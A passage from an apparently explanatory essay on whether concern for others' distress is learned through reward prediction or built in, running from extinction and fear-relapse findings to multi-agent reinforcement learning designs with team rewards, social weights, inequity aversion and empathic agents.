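If Tomas is a friend with an importance of 2 and seems to feel −3, Ruth receives a reward of −6. If she comes to see him as an enemy, the same misery gives her +6. The circuit therefore produces both compassion and pleasure at another's suffering.

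Byrnes suggests that people come to count as friends partly because good things happen when they are around, as when someone gives food to a hungry person. On this account, people learn from experience whose suffering counts, and the inborn circuit supplies the penalty. A regular partner could gain the same protection as a brother without Ruth calculating that he is worth 72 units. In a reply to a reader of *Social drives 1*, Byrnes similarly explains gratitude by saying that someone who receives help begins to see the helper as a friend, finds the friend's happiness rewarding, and so returns the help. He admits to being hazy about how the brain calculates and updates friendship, which determines how long concern outlasts a useful partnership.

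He says he is less confident in the proposal the more specific it gets, and calls the particular social instincts speculative and at best oversimplified. He thinks it plausible that rats have a similar circuit, and takes the trapped-rat results as evidence that rats help only when they feel friendly. But he notes that a simpler mechanism would also explain the helping, such as an inborn pleasure in hearing a happy rat's squeaks.

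### Why the penalty does not fade as a prediction does

With a built-in penalty of 3 units, Tomas's cry keeps a value of −3 for Ruth even after they untie for good. The penalty makes r equal to −3 whenever she hears the cry, so once V reaches −3, the prediction error is −3 − (−3), or 0, and V stays at −3 however many times she hears it. Similarly, touching a hot stove keeps hurting however often nothing worse follows.

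There is an apparent difficulty with this. In Byrnes's circuit, the penalty depends on something Ruth has learned, because neurons trained on her own displeasure have to respond to Tomas's. Byrnes himself argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that learners soon correct this sort of confusion between themselves and others. His answer is that these neurons learn only while Ruth is attending to her own body. When she is thinking about Tomas, their learning rate is 0, and the learning rule becomes:

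V ← V + 0 × (r − V) = V

The neurons keep responding to his misery, but they never receive the signal that his pain does not hurt her. If the brain has no switch that blocks that signal, something else would have to keep the penalty from being corrected.

The penalty can still stop if Ruth avoids thinking about Tomas or comes to see him as less than a person. Neither would erase the circuit, so his suffering could trouble her again as soon as she thought of him as a person.

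Most people first depend on someone else's welfare as children. A small child has selfish reasons to want healthy and happy parents, and Byrnes asks why that concern should survive financial independence when people drop so many other childhood habits. Many adults still worry about parents they no longer need, which fits an inborn penalty for a parent's distress better than a prediction, left over from childhood, that the distress will lead to their own loss. This evidence is weak, though, because adults may still benefit from parents who look after grandchildren and leave inheritances.

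## What happens when the other's distress stops predicting a loss

Ruth and Tomas stop climbing on one rope, and his cries no longer come before any fall of hers. At the end of their last climb his cry had a value of −6, because a fall that cost her 10 units followed six cries in ten. With a learning rate of 0.2, each harmless cry removes a fifth of the value that is left:

| Harmless cries since they untied | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
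|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the cry | −6 | −4.8 | −3.07 | −1.97 | −0.64 | −0.07 |

The value halves about every three complaints, however far apart they are. If Tomas complains every day, Ruth's concern is nearly gone after two weeks, but if he complains once a year, it takes about three years to halve. Concern based only on prediction can therefore look permanent in someone who rarely sees the other person suffer.

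### Spillover and its correction

Millidge and Byrnes disagree about whether a brain with purely selfish rewards would care about others at all. Part of Millidge's argument in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* is that a brain keeping "my pain" and "his pain" entirely separate would have to store every such concept twice and might need twice the experience to learn them. He expects most brains to share the concepts instead, so that some of the value of one's own pain carries over to another's. More should carry over when the two parties are more alike, and he points out that people empathise more with their own group and with species closely related to humans.

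In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes argues that people can learn to value similar things differently, and he uses tofu and feta as an example. The two foods look similar and can both be picked up with a fork, but no adult likes feta because they like tofu. A child who has only eaten tofu may look forward to a first piece of feta, but one bite corrects the mistake, and a word from a parent beforehand may do the same. Similarly, a baby that enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. Byrnes allows that the concepts of eating tofu and seeing someone else eat it continue to overlap, since the same neurons may help represent tofu in both cases. But he argues that a brain able to tell who is eating can also learn to value the two cases differently.

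Byrnes raised this objection in a comment on Millidge's post, using chocolate as the example. Millidge conceded that people lose much of their empathy as they get used to others' pain, and that strong optimization would eliminate the effect. He suggested that where concern lasts, the brain may use the spilled-over signal to trigger a real reward or penalty, depending on whether the other is a friend or an enemy. This is close to Byrnes's own inborn sympathy reward, so neither of them relies on spillover alone to explain lasting concern.

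Some spillover may survive because it takes so little effort. Byrnes says he cringes when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He compares this to a flash at the edge of vision that comes before a blow only 2 percent of the time. Tensing one's stomach 50 times to be ready for one real punch is worthwhile, so it makes sense for the brain to learn only slowly from the 49 false alarms. A reader of Millidge's post similarly thought that a flinch might last, but that a rat that changes its plans to spare another rat gives up enough for learning to remove the habit.

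Millidge also cites brain recordings from Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Their brains responded at first to people from both sides, but then the response to the other side weakened and the response to their own side grew. He interprets this second stage as learned inhibition. If he is right, growing up amid a conflict had suppressed the first response without removing it. But an inborn penalty for others' suffering would produce the same pattern, so the recordings do not show that the first response came from spillover.

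### Kindness that nearly always pays

The reader's suggestion that others' well-being often predicts one's own differs from spillover because, if the prediction is correct, there is no error for learning to remove.

Byrnes replied that people notice when another's distress stops predicting a loss of their own. As a child he could not legally drive, and he started without a second thought once he was old enough. He also dropped his bedtime, his hobbies and his religious practices. Kindness learned for its benefits should end in the same way, and he thinks people recognise this when they distrust flatterers, who may turn on them once circumstances change. He suspected the reader of wanting a kindness that begins in self-interest and then survives by over-generalisation. He objected that, by the same reasoning, people would keep wearing winter coats in the tropics.

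The reader denied that any over-generalisation was needed. Someone who moves from a religious town to a big city may find that quoting the Bible no longer wins approval, but being nice to people still does. This reasonably explains why concern lasts while it is rewarded. But it gives a purely selfish learner no reason to mind the suffering of people who can never do anything for it, once it can tell who they are.

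Gęsiarz and Crockett cite experiments in which a smiling face made people more helpful and cooperative in a single encounter, even though the other person could not repay them later. This looks like a learned expectation applied where it no longer holds. But they also cite evidence that two-day-old babies look longer at happy faces than at fearful or neutral ones, so part of a smile's appeal may exist before any learning about what smiles lead to.

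Matthew Barnett proposed that people turn useful rules into moral ones. Where laws and courts work well, people seldom gain by hurting others. He argued that most people learn this and come to believe that hurting others is wrong as well as unwise, which is why they don't turn on each other as soon as the incentives change. He thought they would adopt other principles given enough time under other conditions. For example, he expects that most people would come to think it wrong to hurt animals if slaughtering them became illegal and taboo.

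Byrnes pointed out that most useful habits never become moral. Wearing comfortable shoes and using a bookmark are usually good ideas, yet people immediately give up bookmarks if a book is too fragile for them. He thinks people treat some rules as moral because they have an inborn drive to follow the norms of those they admire. Barnett agreed that only some habits become moral, and suggested that they are the ones people learn in moral terms. He added that sincere conviction is useful because people will trust someone who thinks stealing is wrong more than someone who merely thinks it is not in the thief's interest.

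In the learning model, a moral rule can outlast its usefulness only if something changes r, the reward that actually arrives, because V alone would fade. Other people's disapproval could do this. If Ruth's friends would despise her for walking past Tomas, his distress still predicts a loss for her, though of a different kind. Guilt could do it without an audience, but only if guilt is inborn or resistant to extinction. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) explores the more radical possibility that learning from rewards and from other people helps to form the reward function itself.

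### Rare losses

Experiments on extinction bear on how quickly a learner like Ruth would lose her concern, although they mostly study learned fear, work for food or drug seeking rather than concern for anyone. One of their best-known findings contradicts the simple learning rule. Suppose one climber falls after every cry of her partner's, so that the cry is worth −10 to her, while Ruth falls after six in ten, so that it is worth −6. The rule predicts that Ruth will lose her concern sooner, because the cry's value has less far to rise. It gets above −1 after 9 harmless cries for Ruth and after 11 for the other climber.

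Animals and people usually show the opposite pattern. A response fades more slowly if the outcome followed the cue only some of the time, according to *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. *The Impact of Continuous and Partial Reinforcement on the Acquisition and Generalization* reports that researchers who study human fear use this intermittent pairing to keep a fear going long enough to measure it.

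A common explanation is that intermittent pairing makes the change harder to detect. The climber who fell after every cry knows at the first harmless one that something has changed, but Ruth has often heard a cry with no fall after it. If the old pattern still held, she would have a 6.4 percent chance of hearing three harmless cries in a row and a 2.6 percent chance of hearing four, so she might become suspicious at about the fourth. If only one cry in ten had led to a fall, it would take 29 harmless cries in a row for the chance to drop below 5 percent. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a simulated agent that inferred its situation from the time since its last reward and also took longer to stop responding after intermittent pairing.

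In ordinary life, a friend's distress is only occasionally followed by a loss of one's own, and learned responses last longest under this kind of intermittent pairing. But rare losses also teach a smaller value. If one cry in ten is followed by a 10-unit loss, each cry acquires a value of only −1. For a concern to be both strong and durable, the rare loss has to be very large, as when a partner's accident occasionally kills both climbers. Intermittent pairing also does little to explain Millidge's spillover, since a child who watches others eat chocolate never tastes any by watching, even occasionally.

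How the link ends may also matter. In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, rats learned to fear a tone that came before a shock. The researchers then weakened the shock step by step for some rats and stopped it at once for others. A later shock without the tone revived less fear of the tone in the rats whose shocks had weakened gradually. One explanation is that a rat treats a sudden stop as a new situation and keeps its old expectation for the old one, but revises that expectation when the change is gradual. Results in people are mixed. *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal* cites some studies in which occasional shocks during extinction made fear less likely to return and others in which they slowed or prevented extinction. If the rat result carried over to partnerships, more concern could be revived after a partnership that ended in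 a day than after one whose stakes shrank over years.

### Where the cries were harmless

Relapse is the best evidence that a learned response can survive extinction. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, Bouton compares the signal after extinction to an ambiguous word, because the learner stores a new meaning alongside the old one. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* applies this idea to people who stop taking a drug in a clinic and start again when they return to the places where they used it.

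Of the signal's two meanings, the one learned during extinction carries over less well to other places. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes fear returning when an animal meets the signal outside the place where extinction happened, even if the new place is unfamiliar. Exposure therapy, which treats fears by having patients face what they are afraid of, also works less well after a change of surroundings.

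The shared-error rule can produce this effect if the learner treats "a cry in the valley" as a cue in its own right. When Ruth first hears Tomas cry in the valley, the cry is worth −6 and the new combination is worth 0. No fall follows, and the two cues share the correction equally. The cry settles at −3 and the combination at +3. These sum to 0, so Ruth is calm and has nothing more to learn. If Tomas then cries out on a beach, only the cry's −3 applies, and half of her old dread comes back.

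Byrnes is right that learners treat different situations differently, but in these experiments learned fear spread to new situations more than learned safety did. Someone who had learned to dread others' distress could therefore keep feeling that dread in every new town, job or family until each proved harmless. Learned concern would then last longer than his examples of bedtimes and street addresses suggest, though it would not be permanent anywhere the person stayed for long.

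### Seeing someone else afraid

Another's distress can also bring back fears that have nothing to do with the sufferer. In *Observation of others' threat reactions recovers memories previously shaped by firsthand experiences* (Haaker, Diaz-Mataix and colleagues, 2021), people learned to fear certain cues and then went through extinction. After they saw another person react to a threat, their bodies responded to the old cues again, although they had suffered nothing new themselves. This response was specific to the setting in which they had seen the other person in danger. Rats that watched another rat's reactions also resumed defensive behavior. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Fear reactions of others recover our own memories of danger* (2021), the effect is stronger in surroundings like those in which the original memory formed.

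Seeing another person's fear thus restored an extinguished fear, much as a fresh shock can. If Ruth saw a stranger panic on a steep slope, she might start to dread Tomas's cries again without falling herself. That would help a learned concern outlast its cause, but the observers in the experiments regained their fear of a cue that had once come before their own pain. Nothing in the experiments shows that they minded what happened to the other person. Haaker and colleagues also extinguished only the fear of the cues, not the response to seeing someone else's fear, which might weaken if people saw such fear often enough with no danger following.

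Seeing another person stay calm can reduce a learned fear. In *Other people as means to a safe end*, people who learned that a cue was safe by watching someone else were less likely to become afraid of it again than people who learned it directly. Ruth might therefore stop fearing Tomas's cries sooner if she watched a third climber hear them and come to no harm.

### After the payments stopped

Zhang and Hackel's experiments come closest to testing whether concern itself persists. Wachtel reports that participants who had gained from the cartoon character's happiness still cared more about it after the rewards stopped, judging by their empathy ratings, effort and gift-card choices.

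Wachtel gives no length of time, which is needed to interpret the result. A purely predictive value would also persist through the first few unpaid scenes. If the character's happiness was worth +6 by the end of training, it would still be worth about +3 after three scenes with no payment, and people with the opposite training would still differ from those participants in the expected direction. Both a fading prediction and a lasting attachment would therefore produce concern soon after the payments end.

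The gift cards are a harder test, because pleasing the character could lower the participant's own score. Someone whose generosity came only from the earlier pairings should become less generous with each choice that lowers their score. Comparing early and late choices would show whether that happened. Showing participants fifty happy scenes without payment and testing them again a month later would be even more informative.

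What participants knew also matters. In Byrnes's example, a child who hears that the white cubes are not tofu can stop expecting tofu before tasting them. If participants understood that the character's happiness would earn them nothing more and still cared about it, that would count against the idea that people stop being kind as soon as they know kindness is no longer rewarded, even if their concern faded within the hour.

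### A helper who never finds out

So far Ruth has only listened to the harmless cries. If she always answers them by helping, she may never discover that they are harmless.

On the rope, she expected −3 if she cut steps for Tomas and −6 if she ignored him. Now they walk on separate paths and his slips cannot hurt her, but she still crosses over and cuts the steps. Her only loss from helping is now the 2 units of effort, so her estimate for helping rises to −2. Ignoring him would bring no loss, but her estimate for that stays at −6 because she updates the estimate only for the action she takes. Since −2 is better than −6, she helps again.

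She would have to ignore five cries before that estimate rose above −2 (it would reach −1.97). How soon this happens depends on how she chooses:

| How Ruth chooses | Average number of cries before she stops helping by default |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the better estimate | She never stops |
| Ignores one cry in 100 at random | 500 |
| Ignores one cry in 10 at random | 50 |
| Ignores a cry more often when the two estimates are closer | About 87 |
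| Knows that the rope is gone and works out the consequences | 0 |

The fourth row uses a common formula for exploration, which is the name AI researchers give to trying actions that seem worse in order to learn about them:

P(ignore) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^gap)

The gap is the estimate for helping minus the estimate for ignoring. At first it is 4, so Ruth ignores about one cry in 56. Each time she ignores a cry without a loss, the gap narrows and she becomes more likely to ignore another. If she had learned to expect a loss of 12 instead of 6, the gap would be 10 and she would ignore only about one cry in 22,000. Under this rule, helping continues for longer after the danger has ended if the original danger was worse.

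Exploration reduces reward while the danger is real. On the rope, Ruth would lose 3 units more by ignoring a cry than by helping, so ignoring one in ten would lose her an average of 0.3 units per cry. A careful learner therefore has good reason to explore very little, which leaves it little chance of noticing that the danger has passed. Learning slowly from outcomes that are better than expected makes this worse. With a learning rate of 0.05 for such outcomes, Ruth would need 22 ignored cries instead of five. With a rate of 0, as in a program whose designers fix its settings after training, no number would be enough.

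Ruth may stop dreading the cry before she stops helping. If she learns about the cry alone, its value rises to −2, because only some work with an axe now follows it. She goes on helping, but calmly. The shared-error rule also treats her helping as a cue. While they were roped together, leaving out the effort, the cry was worth −6 and her help +5, for a total of −1 that reflected the small remaining risk. After they untie, the actual outcome is 0, so the error is +1. Half of it goes to each cue, and they settle at −5.5 and +5.5. Ruth credits her own steps with keeping her safe, so the cry stays almost as frightening as before.

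Without exploring deliberately, Ruth may be too ill, asleep or far away to help, and find that nothing happens to her. A change of surroundings may also disrupt her routine. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* treats habits as impermanent, but it also reports that an action extinguished in one place can return in another.

This is a gap in Byrnes's argument about childhood habits. He accepts that such a habit can last if the adult finds it more appealing than the alternatives, or never thinks of any. He rightly says that the idea of not being nice is too obvious to have escaped anyone. But Ruth can consider ignoring Tomas and reject the idea because of an estimate she has not checked for years. Byrnes's examples mostly involve changes that people know about, such as reaching driving age. The benefits of kindness are harder to trace, so a person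 may never notice when they stop.

Years of helping therefore do not show that someone has a built-in penalty for another's distress. To find out whether Ruth has one, an observer could prevent her from helping on a few dozen harmless occasions and then leave her free to choose. If she had helped only to avoid a fall, she should not start helping again. If sympathy gives her a penalty of 3 units for each unanswered cry and helping takes 2 units of effort, she should go back to cutting steps.

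## Simulated agents with a team reward or a weight on each other's state

In a simulation, the designer writes the reward formula and can change one term, retrain the agents and compare the results. But nobody can look inside Ruth to see whether her reward contains a penalty for Tomas's suffering.

*Multi-agent reinforcement learning* is the study of agents that learn from reward in a shared environment, where each agent's rewards may depend on what the others do. Each agent has a *policy*, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. The agents play many rounds, called episodes, and training shifts each policy towards actions that brought more reward than expected. A *discount factor*, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its size and a reward two steps away for 81 percent.

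Designers have mainly linked simulated agents' rewards in two ways. A team reward gives every agent the same signal, so all of them lose reward when one fails. A socially weighted reward gives each agent its own reward plus a fixed share of another's.

### What a teammate's fault light is worth

Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, each deliver one parcel a minute, and each receives 1 point for every parcel that either delivers. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per minute, each robot's future reward while both keep working is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 20 points. Then B's fault light comes on. If A drives on, B shuts down for good, and A's deliveries alone are worth 10 points. If A stops to repair B, neither delivers anything for three minutes and then both resume, which is worth 20 × 0.9³, or about 14.6 points.

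| Situation | Value to A under the team reward | Value to A if only its own deliveries count |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 20 | 10 |
| Fault, and A drives on | 10 | 10 |
| Fault, and A repairs B | 14.6 | 7.3 |

Under the team reward, A learns that the light predicts a lower reward and that it should stop to make the repair. If A were rewarded only for its own deliveries, the light would not predict its reward, and the repair would only take time away from those deliveries. The light works as a distress cue here even if B does not suffer.

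The light matters only if it adds information. If a camera already shows the fault, A will learn nothing from the light. A also has no reason to prefer B to any other robot. If A could fetch a spare in two minutes, doing so would be worth 20 × 0.9², or 16.2, so A would do better to leave B broken.

A team reward can therefore make one agent look after another attentively, but only as far as the other's trouble affects the score. If a fault damaged B without slowing its deliveries, A would learn to ignore the fault.

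### Which agent gets the credit

Agents often learn badly from a team reward because each one has to work out which changes in the score it caused, a problem called *credit assignment*. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways this goes wrong. If the agents learn separately, one may be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight, which strengthens whatever it happened to be doing at the time. If a single learner controls them all, one agent may become useful while another learns to do nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. In a simulated football team, for example, the weaker player's shots usually turn out worse than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

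Sunehag and colleagues' solution is to split the team's value into one part for each agent:

team value ≈ value_A(what A has observed, A's action) + value_B(what B has observed, B's action)

During training, the sum of the two agents' parts has to predict the team reward, and a single error corrects both parts. The full Rescorla–Wagner model works the same way, with cues instead of agents. The designer does not specify how large each part should be. In a set of two-player maze tasks, agents with this design did much better than agents that learned separately or a single central learner.

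The split changes what A learns from B's fault. B can detect the fault, so B's part can drop from 10 to 0 while A's part stays at 10, and the sum will still be correct. If A can also see the light, the two parts may share the drop. But B's part cannot depend on what A does, so the 4.6-point difference between repairing B and driving on has to appear in A's part. A therefore still learns to repair B, even if it no longer registers the fault as its own loss.

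Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compare what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. During training, a central network called the critic estimates the value of every combination of actions. Each agent's credit is then:

credit = value of what everyone did − average value over this agent's possible actions

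The average weights each action by how often the agent would choose it, and holds the other agents' actions fixed. Suppose A currently repairs B half the time. The average is (14.6 + 10) ÷ 2, or 12.3, so A receives a credit of +2.3 for a repair and −2.3 for driving on. If B breaks down behind a locked door, the team's prospects fall from 20 to 10 whatever A does. The plain team signal would assign A the loss of 10, but the counterfactual method assigns it a credit of 0 because the actual value and the average are both 10.

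Foerster and colleagues tested the method on battles in the video game StarCraft in which each unit saw only part of the field. The method performed significantly better than similar methods, and it is still in use. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard example of a widely adopted idea, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies a similar subtraction to collaborating agents whose actions are pieces of text.

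Better credit assignment thus makes an agent's learning more precise and its response to others' trouble narrower. Trouble that A can't relieve doesn't change its policy. The agents also need the critic only during training. Afterward, A still tends to stop when the light comes on, but it no longer estimates how bad the light is, so it can help B reliably without assigning any value to B's distress.

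### How large a weight?

A socially weighted reward makes the other agent's outcome count directly:

reward to i = r_i + w × r_j

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, r_j is the other agent's, and the designer chooses w. If w is 1 for both agents, each receives the sum of the two rewards, which is a team reward. With a smaller w, the agents can prefer different outcomes.

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to a player, depending on the weight that player puts on the other's points.

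| Own choice and other's choice | Own points | Other's points | Worth at w = 0 | Worth at w = 0.5 | Worth at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, other cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Defect, other cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate, other defects | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defect, other defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator when 3 + 3w > 5, or w > 2/3, and the better reply to a defector when 5w > 1 + w, or w > 1/4. Both conditions have the form of Hamilton's rule, with w in place of relatedness. Compared with defecting, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's own score by 2 points and raises the other's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by 1 and raises the other's by 4.

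When the weight on the other agent's points is between 1/4 and 2/3, an agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Two agents with the same moderate concern for each other, such as a weight of one half, can therefore settle into a pattern in which one always cooperates and the other always defects. The exploited agent gets 0 points but has no reason to defect, because it would gain 1 point and the other would lose 4.

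*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes another common way to write the formula, in which an agent receives a share of its own reward and a share of the group's average. If the two shares add up to 1, an agent in a two-player group passes the 2/3 threshold only if it keeps less than a fifth of its own reward. The weight can also be negative. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) allows any value from −1, for an agent that values harm to others as much as its own welfare, to +1, for one that values others' welfare as much as its own. It then tries to infer each agent's weight from its behavior.

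Whatever its size, the weight is part of the reward, so, like Ruth's built-in penalty, it does not fade with experience.

### Guilt, envy and evolved concern

Much of the work on social rewards between 2018 and 2020 came from DeepMind, an AI company in London. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from economics in which an agent dislikes unequal outcomes:

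reward to i = r_i − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

They compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. Five agents played two games in which they earned a point for every apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earned no points. In Harvest, apples grew back only if the agents left enough of them unpicked. Agents could also fine one another, which took 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target.

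Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. Groups of five agents with guilt solved Cleanup, with two of them regularly clearing the waste. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent could keep the apples growing by fining agents that picked too many.

Part of the benefit came from timing. A selfish agent that overpicks gains immediately and loses much later, so it has trouble learning that the overpicking caused the loss. Guilt and envy produce a penalty as soon as one agent gets more than another, which gives an early signal of a loss that would eventually reach everybody. When Hughes and colleagues delayed that penalty, the benefit disappeared.

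However, neither term amounts to concern for others. The best results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. In a group of five, an envious agent then loses 1.25 points for each extra point that goes to an agent ahead of it, while a guilty agent gains only about 0.01 for each extra point that goes to an agent behind it. Envious agents therefore gain when an agent ahead of them loses points. In a separate two-player game, they pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although this earned them no apples. Agents with guilt gave away some of their own apples. They were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

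Hughes and colleagues considered rewarding the agents for the group's total reward but rejected the idea because it would have assumed the altruism they wanted to explain. A group reward also makes credit assignment harder as the group grows, and it fits agents too closely to the companions they train with.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) then let the social term evolve. Each agent had a small neural network that turned every player's recent rewards into an extra reward for that agent. Agents learned within their lifetimes from their own reward combined with this extra one, while a process modelled on natural selection slowly changed the networks.

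When each agent had its own reward network and met others at random, the networks evolved to make agents selfish, and in Cleanup these agents did no better than agents without reward networks. Cooperation appeared when cooperators mostly played with other cooperators, or when all five players in a game used the same reward network and selection favoured networks whose groups collected the most apples. In Cleanup, the successful networks made other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves. Harvest required a more complicated reward, possibly because an agent there also has to be bothered when others take too much.

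Agents that learned only from their own apples did not learn to value one another's welfare, but selection could build that value into their reward when the benefits of helping went to others with the same network. Hamilton's rule relies on the same division of labour between learning and selection. The agents knew one another's rewards exactly, which no animal does. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing this knowledge with a signal more like a smile or a frown.

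### Too many altruists

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) draws on Kelley and Thibaut's interdependence theory. In that theory, people adjust the payoffs a situation gives them (the "given matrix") according to how they feel about the other person's share, then act on the adjusted payoffs (the "effective matrix"). Adding w × r_j to a player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is one such adjustment.

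McKee and colleagues represented an agent's preference as an angle, called its *social value orientation*. An agent at 0° aims for all the reward to go to itself, one at 45° aims for equal shares, and one at 90° aims for all of it to go to others. The agent receives a penalty that grows with the gap between its preferred angle and the angle of the actual split. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, in random groups of five, on Cleanup and a version of Harvest. The table gives the group's total reward and, in brackets, a measure of equality that runs from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (equal shares).

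| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° (equal shares) | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Altruists produced far more than selfish agents, but most of the reward went to a few of the altruists. Some agents had to eat the apples even though all of them preferred others to have them, so a minority specialised in eating while most specialised in serving the group. Mixed populations avoided much of this problem, and in Cleanup they also produced the most. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) continued this line of work, with particular attention to how agents deal with partners they have never met.

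The angle depends only on how the agents divide the reward, not on how much there is. It is 45° whether two agents get 1 point each or 100 each. An agent that prefers equal shares incurs no penalty when everyone is equally badly off, so its social preference gives it no reason to avoid a disaster that strikes the whole group.

### The robot and the cat

All these agents received other agents' rewards from the simulation itself. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, designed an agent, Empathic DQN, that has to estimate them. It imagines changing places with the other agent, asks its own value network how good that position would be, and mixes the answer with its own prospects:

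target = β × own value + (1 − β) × value of being in the other's place

Here β is the agent's selfishness, and at 1 the agent ignores the other entirely.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a wandering cat and earned a point for every step it survived. When they collided, their positions determined which one was harmed. Harm to the robot ended the episode, and harm to the cat made it disappear. The cat was the only danger in the room, so harming it made the robot safer. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually managed to survive without harming it.

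In a second test, a robot and a human collected batteries, each of which was worth less to them than the one before. The shares were most equal when β was 0.5. A robot with a β of 0.25 ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

Empathic DQN produces the kind of spillover that Millidge described. The designer made the imagined value part of the network's training target, so the correction that Byrnes expected never happens and the spillover is permanent.

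The estimate can still be wrong. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may find it rewarding to plug itself into a wall socket, whereas a cat would not. Their program also needed hand-written code to swap the positions of the robot and the cat, and it had access to the cat's position even when the robot could not see it.

In *EMOTE* (2024), Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues dropped the assumption that the other agent wants the same things as the learner. Their example is someone who loves chocolate and watches another person happily eating liquorice, which the observer dislikes. The observer can understand the pleasure by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. Their program learns such substitutions from the other agent's actions, estimates the other's rewards, and adds them to its own with a fixed weight. They tested it in games where the learner could open a door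 for a trapped agent, or had to refrain from harming an opponent even though doing so would earn the learner points.

### Feeding a hungry partner

The simulations that bear most directly on distress cues compare noticing another's need with having a stake in it. For *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built agents whose only goal was to keep their energy near a healthy level. An agent's *drive*, D, measures how far its energy is from that level. Its reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

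reward = β × (D now − D one step later)

In this formula, β is a scaling constant. An agent gains by eating when it is hungry and loses as it becomes hungry again.

Yoshida and Man used three environments:

- In the food-sharing task, which they based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, one agent (the Possessor) has food and the other (the Partner) can do nothing. Energy is either high or low. At each step the Possessor either eats or passes the food. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.
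- In the grid task, the Possessor moves along a corridor of five positions, with food at one end and the trapped Partner at the other. Energy falls by 0.003 a step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.
- In the field task, both agents move around an open area and can feed each other. An agent with too little energy cannot move, so it needs its partner to bring food. Accidents occasionally immobilise a healthy agent too.

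The agents trained under four conditions. In the first, the Possessor did not observe the Partner's energy, and that energy did not affect its drive. In the second, called cognitive empathy, it observed the Partner's energy. In the third, affective empathy, it did not observe that energy, but 0.5 times the Partner's drive was added to its own. The fourth, full empathy, combined observation with the added drive.

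The agents learned to share only in the last two conditions. In all three environments, agents that only observed their partner's hunger did no better than agents that knew nothing about it. In the food-sharing task, Possessors with the added drive but no view of the Partner passed food often, whether or not the Partner was hungry. Those that could also observe the Partner passed it mainly when the Partner was hungry.

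Yoshida and Man then removed direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network produced from its energy level. Both agents used the same network, as animals of one species have similar faces. The Possessor trained a second network, the decoder, to work out its own energy from its own expressions, then used it to infer the Partner's energy from the Partner's expressions. This is a form of auto-conditioning. The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the grid task, averaged over 20 runs.

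| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the Partner only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Added drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observes, with added drive | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The ranges cover two ways of presenting the Partner's expression, unaltered and decoded. A Partner that starts at the healthy level and never eats would last 333 steps (1 ÷ 0.003), so the Possessors that only observed must have fed it very little.

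Agents with an untrained decoder, which gives a meaningless reading of the Partner's face, still survived much longer than agents without the added drive. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and cannot fully explain it. The effect did not occur in the food-sharing task.

The decoder let the Possessor estimate the Partner's state accurately but gave it no reason to do anything about that state. Auto-conditioning can therefore teach an agent what a sign means without making the sign unpleasant. In rats, by contrast, silence seems to become frightening directly through the rat's own shocks.

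### Why a common end was not enough

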